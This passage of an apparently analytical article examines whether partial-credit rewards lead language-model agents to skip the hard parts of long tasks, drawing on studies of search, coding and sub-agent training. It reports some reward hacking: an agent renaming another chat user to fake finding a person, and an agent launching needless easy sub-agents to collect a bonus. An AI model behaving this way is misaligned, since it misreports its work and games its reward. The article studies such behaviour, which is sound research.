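The gains for o1 and o3-mini suggest that these models could have scored higher than they originally did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse, which Starace and colleagues attribute to prompts that suited OpenAI's models better. The experiment changed two things, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer work.

*TheAgentCompany* describes an omission that looks more deliberate. An agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's name. The paper gives this as an example of agents creating fake shortcuts that leave out the hard part of a task.

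These observations provide little evidence about partial credit as a training reward. PaperBench hid its rubric from the agents, so they could not have worked out which items were worth the effort. The companies that trained the models have not published enough detail to connect the behaviour with any particular reward. Stopping early could equally come from training on short tasks, limits on response length or poor judgement of when the work is complete.

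### Credit for finding part of the evidence

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (October 2026), Huang, Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. They built 14,000 training questions and recorded the smaller questions within each, along with the passages needed to answer them. This let them measure coverage, the share of the smaller questions for which the model had found all the necessary passages.

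One question asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. Answering it takes three steps: identifying the king, identifying his father and finding the father's dynasty. In one search, the model found the evidence for the king and the dynasty but not for the link between father and son, so its coverage was 0.67.

The ordinary reward was the F1 score of the final answer. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of adding credit for coverage. The first added a quarter of the final coverage to the reward for the whole rollout. The second left that reward unchanged and raised or lowered the advantage of the words in each search query, depending on whether that search found more new evidence than the other rollouts did at the same step. Finding the same passage again earned no further credit. Across seven sets of test questions, the average F1 was 51.3 without credit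 for coverage, 52.6 with the addition to the whole reward and 54.3 with credit for individual searches.

They then compared the model trained on answers alone with the one that received credit for individual searches, on 1,200 separate questions:

| Evidence found | Trained on answers alone | With credit for each search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 616 questions | 551 questions |
| Some | 442 questions | 482 questions |
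| All | 142 questions | 167 questions |
| Average coverage | 27.5% | 32.0% |

With partial credit, the model more often found some of the evidence and more often found all of it, so the credit did not teach it to stop at the easy passages. But the credit did little to make the model finish once it had started. When the model found any evidence, it found all of it 26 per cent of the time with the credit and 24 per cent without. It also made only slightly more searches, 2.55 per question instead of 2.45.

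At the same level of coverage, the model trained with credit for searches did not consistently give better answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the credit mainly improved how the model searched for evidence, not how it used it. The comparison is imperfect because the questions at a given level of coverage differ between the two models.

Huang and colleagues tested a rule that withholds credit for a fact until the model has found its prerequisites, as in *WebArena-Pro*. When the credit went to individual searches, this rule gave a lower average F1 than plain coverage (53.0 against 54.3). When the credit was added to the whole reward, the two were almost equal. They also tried giving credit only in groups where every answer had the same score, which is where partial credit should matter most because these groups otherwise provide no training signal. This lost 2.3 of the 3.1 points of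 F1 gained, although it also reduced the total amount of credit. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups that already had a training signal.

### Little direct evidence from training

There is little direct evidence that partial credit teaches models to skip the hard part of a long task. The strongest test would be to train the same agent on the same long tasks, once with partial credit and once with an all-or-nothing reward, and compare how often each version attempts the hard parts. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, though several are relevant.

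The clearest case of a model pursuing easy subgoals comes from *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), which trains an agent to hand parts of a task to copies of itself, called sub-agents. When the agent received a bonus for the number of sub-agents that succeeded, it launched more and more of them on unnecessary easy tasks. A bonus for the share of sub-agents that succeeded avoided this. The extra sub-agents show that the model added easy work, but they are not evidence that it left the hard work undone. In the same project, rewarding sub-agents for their own tasks trained the model better than rewarding them only for the whole task.

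Shang and colleagues offer a reason why a model might do only the easy part of a task even when effort carries no penalty. In a simplified setting where responses have nothing in common, the training pressure on a response is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a task has three equally weighted parts, and a model completes only the two easy ones in 30 per cent of its responses, completes all three in 1 per cent and otherwise earns nothing. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.01 = 0.21. The pressure towards easy-only responses is 0.3 × (0.67 − 0.21) = 0.14, and the pressure towards complete ones is 0.01 × (1 − 0.21) = 0.008. The pressure towards easy-only responses is therefore about 17 times as strong, although a complete response earns more.

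A proof for a simple kind of model and a single prompt shows that middling responses can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time. Giving such responses a low reward, as an all-or-nothing reward does, can speed up learning. In the same paper's experiments on IFBench, partial credit helped in some cases and hurt in others.

The best evidence on the other side comes from long programming tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The reward is the share of the requested checks that the agent's work passes, so passing 3 of 12 earns 0.25. The reward drops to zero if the work breaks any existing feature that the tests cover.

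The rate of full completion rose on all six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

SWE-Marathon asks for complete software systems and allows up to ten hours, but it has only 20 tasks, so the rise is from one finished task to five. If partial credit had taught the model to skip hard requirements, these rates should have fallen. The trained model took a median of 98 steps on DeepSWE instead of 150, but since the rates rose, the shorter runs were not a sign of skipped work.

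Three features of this experiment may explain the result. The reward did not penalize effort. The old tests could cancel the reward but not add to it, so a patch that changed nothing scored 0. This differed from the software tasks where rewarding the raw pass rate led to cautious patches. The model was also already close to finishing many tasks. Before training, its median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86 per cent of the requested tests, which left a few missed requirements to fix rather than one large hard part to attempt.

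Mehta and colleagues do not report a run with an all-or-nothing reward, so the gains do not show that partial credit was the better choice. They work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark once after training.
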